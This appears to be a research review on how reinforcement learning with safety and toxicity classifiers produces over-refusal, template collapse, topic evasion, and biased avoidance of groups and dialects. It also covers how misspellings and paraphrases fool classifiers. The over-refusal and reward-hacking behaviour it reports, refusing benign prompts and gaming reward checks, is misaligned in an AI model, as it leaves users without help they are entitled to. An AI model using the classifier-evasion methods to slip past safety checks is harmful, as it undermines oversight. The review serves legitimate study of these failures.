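| Non-thinking, hybrid | 86.5 | 98.1 | 5.3 | 10.7 | 40.8 |
| Thinking, before training | 43.8 | 59.0 | 6.5 | 13.7 | 55.9 |
| Thinking, guard-only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 95.2 | 11.7 | 53.1 |
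| Thinking, hybrid | 83.4 | 97.4 | 6.2 | 16.6 | 51.2 |

With the guard-only reward, the model became almost perfectly safe by refusing nearly everything in the safety test. It had learned to refuse prompts that resemble those in WildJailbreak, rather than all queries. Its Arena-Hard score fell by only one or two points, and its score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose slightly in both modes. General benchmarks contain few prompts like those in WildJailbreak, so a developer who checked only general benchmarks would hardly have noticed the change.

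The guard-only reward does not by itself favour refusals over other safe answers, since both receive a reward of 1, but training seems to have replaced many answers that were already safe. In non-thinking mode, the larger judge rated 52.5% of the original model's responses unsafe, and about 12.9% were refusals. After training, 96.6% were refusals. Turning every unsafe response into a refusal and leaving the others alone would have raised the refusal rate to only about 65%. Assuming that the rates cover the same prompts, at least 31% of responses must have changed from safe answers into refusals, or at least 48% by WildGuard's ratings.

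The likely reason is that a refusal almost always passes, whereas a response that engages with a harmful prompt may pass on one attempt and be classified as "controversial" on the next. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* predicts this kind of drift towards a few dependable outputs when rewards are 0 or 1.

### How many of the refusals were mistakes?

The model refused 96.6% of the prompts, and most of those refusals were probably proper rather than over-refusals. The team tested on WildJailbreak's evaluation set, which has 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 benign ones. A model that refused every harmful prompt and answered every benign one would have a refusal rate of 90.5%.

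The report doesn't state which prompts the refusal rate covers, but it can't be only the 210 benign ones if the model responded to each prompt once, because no whole number of refusals out of 210 rounds to 5.3% or 96.6%. If the rate covers all 2,210 prompts, 96.6% is about 2,135 refusals. Only 2,000 of the prompts are harmful, so the model refused at least 135 of the benign ones, or about 64%. In thinking mode, the same arithmetic gives at least 104, or about half. The true figures are higher if the model answered any of the harmful prompts.

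The rate could also cover only the harmful prompts, in which case it includes no over-refusal. The first reading fits better because the team presents the combined set as its test set, but only separate figures could settle this. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) splits the same prompts into two tests, using the 2,000 harmful ones for safety and the 210 benign ones for over-refusal.

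The low refusal rate under the hybrid reward also needs careful interpretation. On the whole set, 5.3% is about 117 refusals, so the model refused at most 6% of the harmful prompts. The original model refused more often. The rate fell because every training prompt was harmful and the hybrid reward penalised every refusal, including those that most people would consider proper. The response that earned the highest reward was one that engaged with the harmful request, scored well on WorldPM for helpfulness and still passed Qwen3Guard.

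The team gives an example of such a response. The prompt asks how to make a grandmother's fall down the stairs look like an accident, supposedly for a thriller. The original model invented a mechanical trap and described how the culprit would cover it up. After hybrid training, the model gave advice on the characters' motives, red herrings, ambiguous evidence, and the consequences of the crime. This advice would be more useful to a novelist than an apology, while giving little help to someone planning a murder.

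The hybrid reward traded some safety for its low refusal rate. The larger judge rated 13.5% of responses unsafe in non-thinking mode and 16.6% in thinking mode, compared with 0.3% under the guard-only reward. WildGuard rated only 1.9% and 2.6% of the hybrid-reward responses unsafe. Before training, WildGuard had flagged about two-thirds as many non-thinking responses as the larger judge did, but after hybrid training it flagged only about one-seventh as many. This suggests that the remaining harm is mostly of a kind that guard models miss. It could also mean that the larger judge is too strict with answers that discuss a harmful subject without giving real help. Distinguishing between these explanations would require human ratings, which the report doesn't have for these responses.

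The hybrid reward also lowered the GPQA score in thinking mode from 55.9 to 51.2, a larger drop than with the guard-only reward. The team plays this down. The Arena-Hard score rose, as expected after training on a preference model.

### Changing the subject

Models that only continue a text, like those in the early detoxification work, do not typically refuse. Their equivalent is to give a vague continuation or change the subject. If a model learned to do this in training, its output should depend less on the prompt.

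In *Let the Models Respond*, Scalena, Sarti and colleagues (2023) compared two ways of detoxifying the chat models RedPajama 3B and Falcon 7B: reinforcement learning with a hate-speech classifier as the reward, and fine-tuning on counter-narratives, which are replies that argue against a hateful statement. They tested the models on 5,549 toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and scored the responses with Perspective. Reinforcement learning cut the number of toxic responses by about a quarter for RedPajama and a fifth for Falcon. Fine-tuning did slightly better on RedPajama and about equally well on Falcon.

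Scalena and colleagues then estimated how much each token of the prompt had influenced each token of the response, using gradients, which measure how sensitive the model's output is to small changes in its input. They calculated the entropy of these estimates, which is high when all parts of the prompt matter about equally and low when a few words dominate. Fine-tuning made the influence more even, while reinforcement learning left it much as it had been, with a few words of the prompt strongly shaping the start of the response.

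The entropy can't show whether the RL-trained models use the prompt as they did before, so this result isn't evidence against topic avoidance. Scalena and colleagues scaled the influence scores for each token to add up to 1, so the entropy measures how influence is divided among the words of the prompt, but not the prompt's total influence. A model that had started to ignore its prompts could have the same entropy as one that followed them closely. A model can also depend heavily on a prompt in order to avoid its subject, because it has to recognise the subject first.

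The study did not measure whether responses stayed on topic, but one of its printed examples looks like evasion. Given an insulting generalisation about Black people's looks, the RL-trained Falcon praised the writer's prose, called him a fan of "Stan Dickens" and added that we are all brothers and sisters. The fine-tuned Falcon called the statement offensive and explained why. Perspective rated the rambling reply as more toxic than the rebuttal, with scores of 0.32 and 0.13. One example proves little. There is better evidence on the separate question of whether detoxification makes models avoid particular groups.

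### Over-refusal in models that see images

Models that take images as well as text can go wrong in the same way. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters on a safety task in which the model should answer benign requests about an image and refuse risky ones. The study scored answers with hand-written rules rather than a learned classifier, so it can show how a badly balanced reward affects a policy but not how classifier errors do.

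The simplest reward in the study searches the response for phrases such as "I cannot" and combines the result with a risk label for the prompt:

| Prompt | Refusal earns | Answer earns |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Benign | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

Unlike the guard-only reward, this one penalises refusing benign requests, but Yao and colleagues designed it to still favour refusal. The model doesn't see the label and has to judge the risk itself. If we ignore ambiguous prompts and let p be the probability that a prompt is risky, refusing earns 3p − 1.5(1 − p) on average, and answering earns the negative of that. Refusing therefore has the higher average reward whenever p is above one-third.

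In the training set without ambiguous prompts, 234 of 649 prompts (36%) were risky. A model that could not tell risky prompts from benign ones would earn more by refusing everything (+0.12 per prompt) than by answering everything (−0.12). The reward also deducts 0.01 for every word. If a refusal takes ten words and an answer a hundred, refusing earns more once the chance that a prompt is risky reaches about 23%. On benign prompts, any text without a refusal phrase earns the same 1.5 points before this deduction, so a short, empty reply earns more than a full answer.

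To measure gaming, Yao and colleagues had a larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, compare each response with a reference answer. A response counted as reward hacking if it was a needless or stock refusal, generic or irrelevant, or too cautious to be helpful. The researchers tested two other rewards this way. One added points for using words from the reference answer, and the other also added points for naming things visible in the image. The table shows the percentage of responses that counted as hacking when the test set contained no ambiguous prompts.

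| Model size | Simplest reward | With reference answer | With image keywords as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6 | 25.5 | 27.7 |
| 4 billion | 33.2 | 16.6 | 20.0 |
| 8 billion | 19.1 | 14.5 | 17.2 |
| 32 billion | 18.3 | 11.9 | 14.1 |

Larger models hacked the reward less, but they still did it. With the simplest reward, the judge scored 54.9% of the 32-billion-parameter model's responses lower than its responses from before reinforcement learning. Ambiguous prompts raised the smallest model's rate from 42.6% to 48.1%, which is unsurprising because the reward gives 1.5 points more for refusing such prompts than for answering them.

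Yao and colleagues also calculated the hacking rate among only the responses that earned more reward than the original model's response to the same prompt. In several settings this rate was higher than the overall rate, which they take as confirmation that training creates new failures. The responses that gained reward were often bad, but the original responses may have been just as bad, so the before-and-after scores are stronger evidence.

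Yao and colleagues do not separate over-refusal from the other failures in their hacking rates. The difference between the last two columns comes closest to a separate figure for false visual evidence. The third reward counts words in the response that match a list of things in the image, which averages about 19 items, so a response can earn points by naming objects irrelevant to its answer. At every model size, hacking was 2 to 3 percentage points more common with this reward than without it. The test set had only 320 prompts, so the gap for the smallest model amounts to about seven responses, but a gap in the same direction at every size is more credible than any single comparison.

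In a separate experiment on questions about charts, a large model judged whether each response was based on the image, and hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues conclude that the reliability of the check is what matters. That is plausible, but this experiment changed the task as well as the checker.

To study template collapse, in which a model gives the same stock reply whatever the input, one experiment used a deliberately extreme reward. The exact sentence "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request" earned 5 points, other responses containing "sorry" or "cannot" earned 1, and everything else lost 1. Long responses received an additional penalty. The reward ignored whether the prompt was risky, so the experiment shows how quickly different algorithms learn a shortcut, not how often real safety rewards produce one.

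GRPO led to hacking in 48% to 53% of responses, depending on model size. RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the others in its group, led to 67% or 68%. The rate for DAPO, a variant of GRPO, was 67.2% on the smallest model and 45.5% on the model with 8 billion parameters. Yao and colleagues attribute GRPO's lower hacking rate to its division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which shrinks extreme rewards. Suppose one response in a group of eight contains the exact sentence and gets a reward of 5, while the other seven get −1. That response has an advantage of 6 under RLOO but about 2.6 under GRPO, so the sentence spreads more slowly under GRPO. When the rewards in a group are close together, as they often are late in safety training, the division magnifies their differences instead, so GRPO's lower hacking rate here may not carry over to a reward from a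 guard model.

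## Do models learn misspellings and disguised wording to pass the classifier?

A policy can get a safe score by refusing or changing the subject. In principle, it could also keep the harmful content and change only the words that the classifier reacts to, as people do when they misspell a slur to get past a website's moderation. Many experiments show that such changes fool classifiers, but there is little evidence on whether policies learn to make them during reinforcement learning.

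### Early attacks on toxicity classifiers

In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) altered nine sample phrases from Perspective API's newly opened demonstration website. They misspelled the abusive words or broke them up with punctuation or spaces, and the toxicity scores fell from 79–91% to 2–20%. A change that worked in one phrase was likely to work in another. The researchers had no access to the model beyond the scores it returned, and a policy likewise receives only scores from its reward classifier.

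Pure nonsense would have been a poor way to earn reward. Perspective gave most random or misspelled words a score of 34%, so a reward of 1 minus the score would have been 0.66. A friendly everyday sentence typically earns over 0.9.

Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, attacked seven hate-speech detectors. They measured each detector's F1 for hate speech, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when the detector misses hate speech or raises false alarms. Five detectors worked on whole words, so they usually didn't recognize misspelled ones. The most damaging change to spacing lowered the F1 of all five to almost zero. The other two worked on short sequences of characters, many of which survive a misspelling. Changes to spelling and spacing lowered their F1 from 0.75 to 0.54 at worst. In most cases, training on altered examples recovered most of the F1 lost to typos,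 but it didn't help the word-based detectors with the most damaging spacing change.

Perspective had improved by then. The nine phrases altered in 2017 now scored between 0.38 and 0.94, but a new combination of changes lowered all nine scores to 0.37 or less. *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks* (2018) describes a defence that restores the original spelling before Perspective scores the text. This brought the toxicity scores back up.

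### Current classifiers

Newer classifiers are still vulnerable. *ContiGuard* (Kang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine toxicity detectors on comments altered in nine ways. Six of the alterations change spelling, one replaces phrases with abbreviations or slang, and two add text around the comment. On average, the detectors lost between 14.4% and 35.8% of the accuracy they had on ordinary comments. Perspective classified 64.7% of the altered comments correctly and OpenAI's Moderation API 62.5%, both about a quarter less than on ordinary comments.

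Abbreviations and slang reduced accuracy the most, leaving the nine detectors right about 53% of the time on average, which is little better than guessing if half the comments were toxic. Fine-tuning a detector on one kind of alteration often left it close to guessing on the others. Kang and colleagues chose extreme alterations and note that the ones people write are milder, so the losses on real comments are probably smaller. The extreme cases matter more for a reward classifier, because training reinforces the outputs that score highest.

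Guard models have similar trouble. *PL-Guard* (Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues, 2025) added random typos and other noise to 900 Polish texts, most of them written by language models. Llama Guard 3's F1 fell from 0.840 to 0.753, WildGuard's from 0.766 to 0.675, and multilingual PolyGuard-Qwen's from 0.924 to 0.882. A small classifier the researchers trained on their own Polish data fell only from 0.927 to 0.913. These figures don't show how much of the loss was missed harm and how much was false alarms. The noise was also random, not chosen to raise a reward score.

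*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tested rewording instead of misspelling, giving six guard models paraphrases that kept each text's meaning. When a guard had confidently rated the original unsafe, the paraphrase changed its verdict in 36% to 75% of cases, depending on the guard. For texts confidently rated safe, the figure was below 1%. The high percentages seem to come from small samples (35.71%, for instance, is 5 in 14), so they are imprecise. Some of the changed verdicts may also have corrected false alarms. Still, a policy that rewords a harmful answer often enough would probably find a version that passes.

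### Surface patterns that training amplifies

In all these tests, somebody else altered the text, whereas a policy would have to write the altered version itself. *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) provides the closest evidence that a policy can do this, but it studied Sudoku puzzles, translation and summarisation rather than toxicity.

For the Sudoku experiment, the researchers trained a small classifier to recognise valid grids from a million examples, including 500 invalid grids that they had deliberately mislabelled as valid. All 500 ended in the digit 7, and no other example did. The classifier was 99.3% accurate on new examples of the same kind, yet it accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 in a separate test. When the classifier supplied the reward, about 85% of the policy's grids ended in 7, and fewer than 15% were valid. A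 model trained to imitate the examples labelled valid produced valid grids 74.7% of the time.

The translation experiment used real human judgments from experts who had marked errors in English translations of Chinese texts. A reward model learned from these to predict whether each word was free of error. The experts had almost never marked an ellipsis as an error, so an ellipsis earned nearly the full reward anywhere in a translation. After training, more than three-quarters of the policy's translations contained one. In another run, the word "conduct" became common in the same way, often in sentences where it made no sense. BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, was 23.1 before reinforcement learning and never rose above 21.0 during it.

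The reward classifier judged whether a summary was faithful to its source articles, but its training data contained no summaries shorter than seven tokens. Because of this gap, more than 90% of the trained policy's summaries had two tokens or fewer.

A KL penalty didn't reliably prevent these patterns. The translation runs that produced the ellipses used a KL coefficient (beta) of 0.1, and in another translation experiment, with a different reward model, the policy repeated itself even under a large penalty. Pang and colleagues suspect that blocking one favoured word would lead the model to other patterns that are harder to spot.

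Reinforcement learning can make a meaningless surface feature more common because a learned reward favours it. But neither ellipses nor "conduct" is a misspelling, and both were already part of the policy's normal output, so training had plenty of examples to reward. Misspelled insults are usually much rarer.

### Rewriting toxic sentences

Detoxification by rewriting is a likely place for misspelling to appear, if it appears at all. The policy must turn a toxic sentence into a polite one with the same meaning, so developers may combine the reward for low toxicity with one for similarity to the original.

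Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Text Detoxification*, fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 on about 2,000 toxic sentences paired with human rewrites. They then trained the models with GRPO on

reward = λ × non-toxicity + similarity.

A small classifier estimates the probability that the rewrite is non-toxic. Another model measures similarity by converting both sentences into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and comparing the lists. The weight λ sets how much non-toxicity counts, and the final models used λ = 5.

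The similarity term rewards changing as little as possible. Suppose that the original sentence says an idiot wrote the plan. The policy could misspell "idiot" or write that the plan has serious flaws. With invented scores, the rewards might be:

| Rewrite | Non-toxicity | Similarity | Reward, λ = 1 | Reward, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelled insult | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.85 | 5.45 |
| Polite criticism | 0.97 | 0.70 | 1.67 | 5.55 |

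At a λ of 1, the misspelling gets a higher reward than the polite version because its advantage in similarity outweighs its lower non-toxicity score. At a λ of 5, the polite version gets a slightly higher reward. The misspelling gets the higher reward whenever its shortfall in non-toxicity is smaller than its advantage in similarity divided by λ. If the classifier gave both versions the same non-toxicity score, the misspelling would get the higher reward at any λ.

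Many small edits are legitimate. When the only toxic part of a sentence is a swearword added for emphasis, deleting the word is correct and scores well for both similarity and non-toxicity. Disguising a word scores better than deleting it mainly when the insult is the point of the sentence. The policy might not have to invent the disguise, since people who post abuse often mask words themselves. If the classifier misses a masked word, copying the sentence unchanged gets the maximum similarity score and a good non-toxicity score.

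### What makes misspelling hard to learn

The KL penalty discourages wording that is rare under the reference policy. Suppose that the reference policy writes the polite version a million times as often as the misspelled one. The misspelled version's reward is 0.18 higher at a λ of 1. With a beta of 0.1, the formula for the optimum multiplies its frequency relative to the polite version by exp(0.18/0.1), or about six, so it is still extremely rare. It would become more common than the polite version only if beta were below about 0.013.

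Some safety runs use a weaker penalty than that, as *Jev-as-a-Reward* did, but the policy still has to write the misspelling by chance first. Yu and colleagues sampled four rewrites of each of roughly 10,900 sentences in each of five passes through the data, or about 219,000 rewrites in total. If each rewrite had a one-in-a-million chance of containing the misspelling, it would probably not appear once, let alone the few hundred times that patterns needed in Lyu and colleagues' runs.

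However, Yu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 2, which spreads a model's choices more evenly over possible tokens and so makes rare wording more common. At that setting, odds of a million to one against a single token shrink to about a thousand to one, so a one-token misspelling could have come up around 200 times. The million-to-one figure is also a guess. Masked swearwords are common online, so a model that learned from web text may write them far more readily than random typos.

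A fluency reward based on a language model's probabilities or a grammar classifier would also discourage misspellings, because a misspelled word lowers the sentence's probability and may make the grammar classifier reject it. Yu and colleagues used no fluency reward, and they think that clipping and the KL penalty kept the rewrites fluent.

These safeguards do little against disguises made of ordinary words. Veiled insults are correctly spelled and read fluently, and the reference policy may produce them fairly often. The same may be true of answers that open with a refusal and then comply.

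### What the rewriting studies observed

Yu and colleagues report no misspelled or masked insults among their models' rewrites. A grammar classifier accepted 88.4% of the trained Llama model's rewrites and 93.1% of those from a version fine-tuned on all the human pairs without reinforcement learning. Misspellings could explain part of that difference, but informal phrasing could explain it just as well, since the same classifier accepted only 88.2% of the human rewrites.

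Najafi, Tavan and Colreavy (2024), in *Marsan at PAN 2024 TextDetox*, trained a rewriting model with PPO for a detoxification competition. Their introduction describes a reward based on both similarity and toxicity, but the formula contains only a toxicity classifier's score and a KL penalty, and the conclusion leaves a similarity reward to future work. The model was therefore not rewarded for keeping the sentence almost unchanged. Reinforcement learning improved the English results slightly, raising the share of non-toxic rewrites from 79.6% to 80.8% and similarity to the original from 0.875 to 0.89.

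They report no misspellings either. Human raters gave the system 0.89 on a sample of 100 English texts, the second-best result in the competition, and would presumably have marked down an insult with one letter changed. Frequent misspelling is therefore unlikely in this run, though rare misspellings might not appear in a sample of 100.

The automatic toxicity scores in both papers are weaker evidence. The two rewriting papers took their test classifiers from the ParaDetox and PAN 2024 projects. Among the nine detectors Kang and colleagues tested, the classifiers from those projects were right on only 56% and 58% of altered comments, so a masked insult could easily have counted as a successful rewrite. Researchers could check for this with little effort by counting non-dictionary words before and after training, or by correcting the spelling of the outputs and scoring them again. Neither paper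 reports such a check.

None of these studies clearly shows a policy learning to misspell toxic words to pass a classifier. Learned misspelling is still a reasonable prediction, because classifiers do miss altered words and Pang and colleagues' policies exploited surface features. It is most plausible when a similarity reward favours small edits, the KL penalty is weak and the policy already writes masked words fairly often.

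There is slightly more evidence for subtle toxicity in ordinary wording. When Yu and colleagues increased the weight on non-toxicity, λ, from 5 to 7, the share of rewrites that a separate test classifier judged non-toxic fell from 95.98% to 95.23%. They suggest that the reward classifier may have missed subtle toxicity that the test classifier detected, in which case giving its score more weight couldn't remove that toxicity. They also acknowledge that their method handles implicit toxicity poorly. But the drop is only five of the 671 test sentences, which could easily be chance, and the policy didn't necessarily learn the toxicity that remains after training.

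## Why do detoxified models avoid some groups and dialects?

If a classifier scores harmless sentences slightly worse when they name a religion or use a dialect, a policy can also raise its score by mentioning that religion or using that dialect less often. There is plenty of evidence that classifiers have this bias, and some that it affects models detoxified without reinforcement learning. There is less evidence from reinforcement learning, and most of it concerns rewards other than toxicity.

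### Identity terms

An early toxicity classifier from Jigsaw gave an unreasonably high score to the sentence "I am a gay man". In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) traced the problem to how often identity terms (words that name a social group) appeared in toxic training comments. The classifier was trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Human raters had labelled each comment as toxic or not.

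The table shows how often some of these terms occurred. The last column is an estimate that assumes 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the researchers' test set.

| Term | Share of toxic comments with the term | Share of all comments with the term | Estimated share of comments with the term that are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
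| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% |

If all one knew about a comment was that it contained the word "gay", the best guess would be that it was toxic. A network that reads the whole sentence could learn to distinguish insults from people describing themselves, but it needs enough harmless examples to do so. Dixon and colleagues concluded that their data had too few.

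To measure the bias, they generated 77,000 test sentences by inserting 51 identity terms into templates. Half the sentences were harmless ("I am a … person, ask me anything") and half were toxic ("I hate all …"). An unbiased classifier would raise false alarms equally often for every term, so the researchers added up how far each term's false alarm rate was from the overall rate. They then retrained the classifier with 4,620 extra passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen to supply harmless uses of the affected terms. This reduced the total by 29%, whereas adding the same number of random passages raised it slightly. The AUC on ordinary comments barely changed, from 0.960 to 0.959, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed both the bias and the improvement.

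Testing each group separately can also hide the bias. Dixon and colleagues simulated a classifier that separates toxic from harmless comments well within each of three groups (AUC 0.93) but gives higher scores to all comments about one group. When they pooled the comments, the AUC fell to 0.79. The pooled comparison matters more for a reward because a policy can often choose whether to mention a group at all.

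### African-American English

A sentence that names no group can also get a high toxicity score if it is written in a dialect such as African-American English (AAE). AAE has its own grammar and vocabulary and is common among Black Americans, though not all of them use it and some other people do. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which Perspective assigned a toxicity score of 6% to "I saw him yesterday" and 95% to "I saw his ass yesterday", which AAE speakers understand as equally harmless.

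Sap and colleagues trained one classifier on about 25,000 labelled tweets and another on about 100,000. They used a statistical model to estimate each tweet's dialect from its words. The first classifier labelled 46.3% of non-offensive tweets in African American English (AAE) as offensive, but only 9.0% of those in White-aligned English, the researchers' term for the language typical of White users. The second wrongly labelled 26.0% of AAE tweets and 4.5% of White-aligned tweets as abusive.

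The first classifier, however, missed harm more often in White-aligned tweets. It labeled 7.9% of the offensive or hateful ones unobjectionable, compared with 1.1% of those in AAE. Used as a reward, it would therefore discourage harmless AAE and miss more abuse in White-aligned English.

The labels are part of the cause. In a separate experiment, crowdworkers rated 1,351 tweets and judged that AAE tweets could offend someone in 42.5% of their ratings. This fell to 33.1% when the instructions pointed out the dialect, and to 30.1% when workers were asked to consider the author's likely race. About three-quarters of the workers described themselves as White. A classifier that reproduced the original labels perfectly would still be biased. The false alarm rates above are therefore probably too low, since they count only cases where the classifier was harsher than the labels.

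### From a modest bias to near-silence

The formula for the optimum under a KL penalty shows how much a bias like this can grow in training. For two outputs a and b to the same prompt, dividing one probability by the other cancels the constant Z and leaves

π(a) / π(b) = π₀(a) / π₀(b) × exp( (r(a) − r(b)) / β ).

Suppose two harmless sentences differ only in that one names a group, and that sentence gets a reward 0.2 lower. With a beta of 0.05, training divides the odds of the sentence that names the group by exp(4), or about 55. If the reference policy named the group in 10% of such cases, the trained policy would do so in 0.2%. The next table shows how often the trained policy would name the group at other score gaps and values of beta, again starting from 10%.

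| Beta | Gap of 0.05 | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.3% | 3.9% | 1.5% |
| 0.05 | 3.9% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.07% | 0.0005% | less than one in a billion |

These gaps are realistic for Perspective. Its scores for AlgorithmWatch's two sentences, about a Black woman and a French man, differed by 0.29. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) found average scores of 0.36 for AAE tweets and 0.26 for White-aligned ones. The two sets of tweets differ in content as well as dialect, so the 0.10 difference is only a rough guide to the gap between equivalent sentences.

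The calculation assumes that training reaches the optimum, which it seldom does. It also assumes that some replies avoid the penalty, which is nearly always true because the policy can refuse or change the subject. If every possible reply to a question about Ramadan had to mention Islam, and each lost 0.2 in reward for it, the penalty would cancel out and the policy would answer as before.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards for each prompt's responses, so even a tiny gap in reward can have a large effect when the responses are otherwise equally civil. Most groups of responses vary in other ways, which makes the gap matter less.

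### Two studies of detoxified models

Two studies from 2021 measured what happens to a model's handling of groups and dialects when developers detoxify it. Neither used reinforcement learning. They filtered text, fine-tuned models or guided generation with a classifier. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, applied four methods to GPT-2 medium, using reader comments labelled for toxicity:

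- Fine-tuning continues the model's training on non-toxic comments only.
- PPLM (plug and play language models) adjusts the model's internal state during writing, using the gradient of a toxicity classifier.
- GeDi combines the model's probabilities with those of a smaller model trained on non-toxic text.
- Output filtering samples ten continuations and returns the one that a classifier scores as least toxic.

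The first test measured perplexity on existing tweets. Perplexity rises when a model assigns lower probability to what people wrote. PPLM multiplied it by 2.1 on harmless White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on tweets containing terms such as "gay" or "Muslim". The second set excluded every tweet that Perspective flagged, so the model got much worse at predicting text that Perspective rated as acceptable. Perplexity also rose more on AAE tweets than on White-aligned ones. Under GPT-2, it was already about three times as high on AAE tweets, and the ratio rose to almost 400 as the researchers strengthened GeDi.

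In the second test, the models continued 50 AAE and 50 White-aligned tweets from their first halves. Crowdworkers compared each continuation with one from the original GPT-2, without knowing the scores. All four methods reduced toxicity but usually lowered quality too, and quality fell more for AAE prompts on all three measures (topic, fluency and style). The decline was largest for staying on topic. Workers preferred GeDi's continuations for topic only half as often with AAE prompts as with White-aligned ones. Fifty prompts per dialect is a small sample, and some of the general loss in quality may come from training the detoxifiers on reader comments and testing them on tweets. That mismatch could also affect AAE more, if the comments contain less of it.

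Welbl and colleagues filtered the training data of a larger model, with 1.4 billion parameters. They removed web documents whose Perspective score exceeded 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, and trained a new model on the rest. The strictest threshold kept only 22% of the documents. By comparison, they give 0.7 to 0.9 as the advisable range of thresholds for moderating comments.

They measured loss, the logarithm of perplexity, on Wikipedia sentences about different groups. The model trained on unfiltered data did about equally well on text about female and male actors, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering raised both losses, but the one for female actors rose more. Among ethnic groups, the original model had its lowest loss on text about Hispanic Americans, at 3.46, compared with 3.68 for European Americans. But filtering raised the loss most on text about Hispanic Americans, so it introduced a bias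 that the original model didn't have.

The original model's loss was already higher on AAE tweets (5.53) than on White-aligned tweets (4.77), and filtering widened the gap by raising the loss more on AAE tweets. Welbl and colleagues plot the increases for each group but don't give the numbers. For scale, the strictest filter raised the loss by 0.17 on the web documents that Perspective scored as least toxic and by 0.90 on those it scored above 0.5.

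### Does the finding carry over to reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning probably has an effect in the same direction. Xu and colleagues attribute the effect to biased toxicity labels rather than to any particular method, and expected other ways of controlling a model's output to behave similarly. Of their four methods, output filtering is the closest to reinforcement learning, since it also samples complete texts and favours those with low toxicity scores. It caused the same loss of topic on AAE prompts. Like Welbl and colleagues' strict filters, a reward of 1 minus the Perspective score responds to small differences in score among texts that no moderator would remove.

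Perplexity can rise enormously when a method interferes with every token, as PPLM and GeDi do, but a reward for the whole text can make a group almost disappear with little change in perplexity. In the earlier example, the sentence that names a group became 55 times less likely relative to the other, which lowers the natural log of the odds by 4, whatever the length of the text. Over 100 tokens, that adds only 0.04 to the loss per token, which raises perplexity by about 4%.

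Welbl and colleagues give a similar warning about filters. If a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, filtering can raise the loss per token on a text of n tokens by at most −ln(ε)/n. Even if ε is one in 100 million, the limit for a text of 100 tokens is only 0.18. A filter that rejected almost every text about women could therefore look harmless by this measure. To find out whether reinforcement learning has made a model avoid a group, researchers can count how often the model mentions the group in its own writing.

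Some of the decline in mentions of identity terms is what developers want, because much of the text that contains these terms is abuse. Based on Dixon and colleagues' data, a classifier that removed every toxic comment and nothing else would reduce the share of comments containing "gay" from 0.5% to an estimated 0.23%. The useful comparison is therefore between harmless mentions before and after training, and identifying those mentions requires human judgment or a classifier without the same bias.

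### Avoiding a topic, changing dialect and misunderstanding one

Loss of coverage in these studies can mean that a model avoids writing about a group, stops writing in its dialect, or becomes worse at understanding people who use that dialect. Higher perplexity on AAE tweets could reflect any of these. They also require different explanations. A reward acts directly on what the policy writes, but it affects comprehension only through parameters that writing and reading share. Filtering the training data instead removes text the model could have learned the dialect from.

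The closest direct measurements in models trained with reinforcement learning are of changes in dialect. In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) followed ten open model families through supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected replies, and reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning used rewards that a program can check, and none of them came from a toxicity classifier.

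The researchers wrote 287 requests in standard American English and in several other varieties. They measured convergence, which is 1 if the replies differ between varieties as much as the requests do and 0 if they don't differ at all. They ignored wording that a reply had copied from the request. For one seven-billion-parameter model, OLMo-2, convergence changed as follows:

| Stage | British spelling | AAE features |
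|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.171 | 0.022 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.120 | near 0 |
| After DPO | 0.058 | near 0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.060 | near 0 |

The AAE features had disappeared before reinforcement learning began. If chat models generally behave like this one, their ordinary replies would contain very little AAE for a toxicity reward to suppress. The early detoxification studies, by contrast, trained GPT-2 without a supervised chat stage to remove the dialect first.

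OLMo-2 could still produce AAE after DPO. When the researchers asked it to reply in the user's variety, it used AAE features at 57% of the rate in authentic text, compared with 0.9% in its default replies. Kou and colleagues also compared matched pairs of replies to see which ones DPO had made more likely. Their registered analysis gave a clear result in only two of the ten families. They chose another analysis after registering their plans, which makes its result less secure. In that analysis, which adjusted for how likely each reply was beforehand, DPO favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching AAE and Singaporean English in all ten families.

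*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found a similar default in six instruction-tuned models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. All six preferred continuations in standard American English even when the preceding text was in AAE, and grammar triggered this preference more strongly than other features of the dialect.

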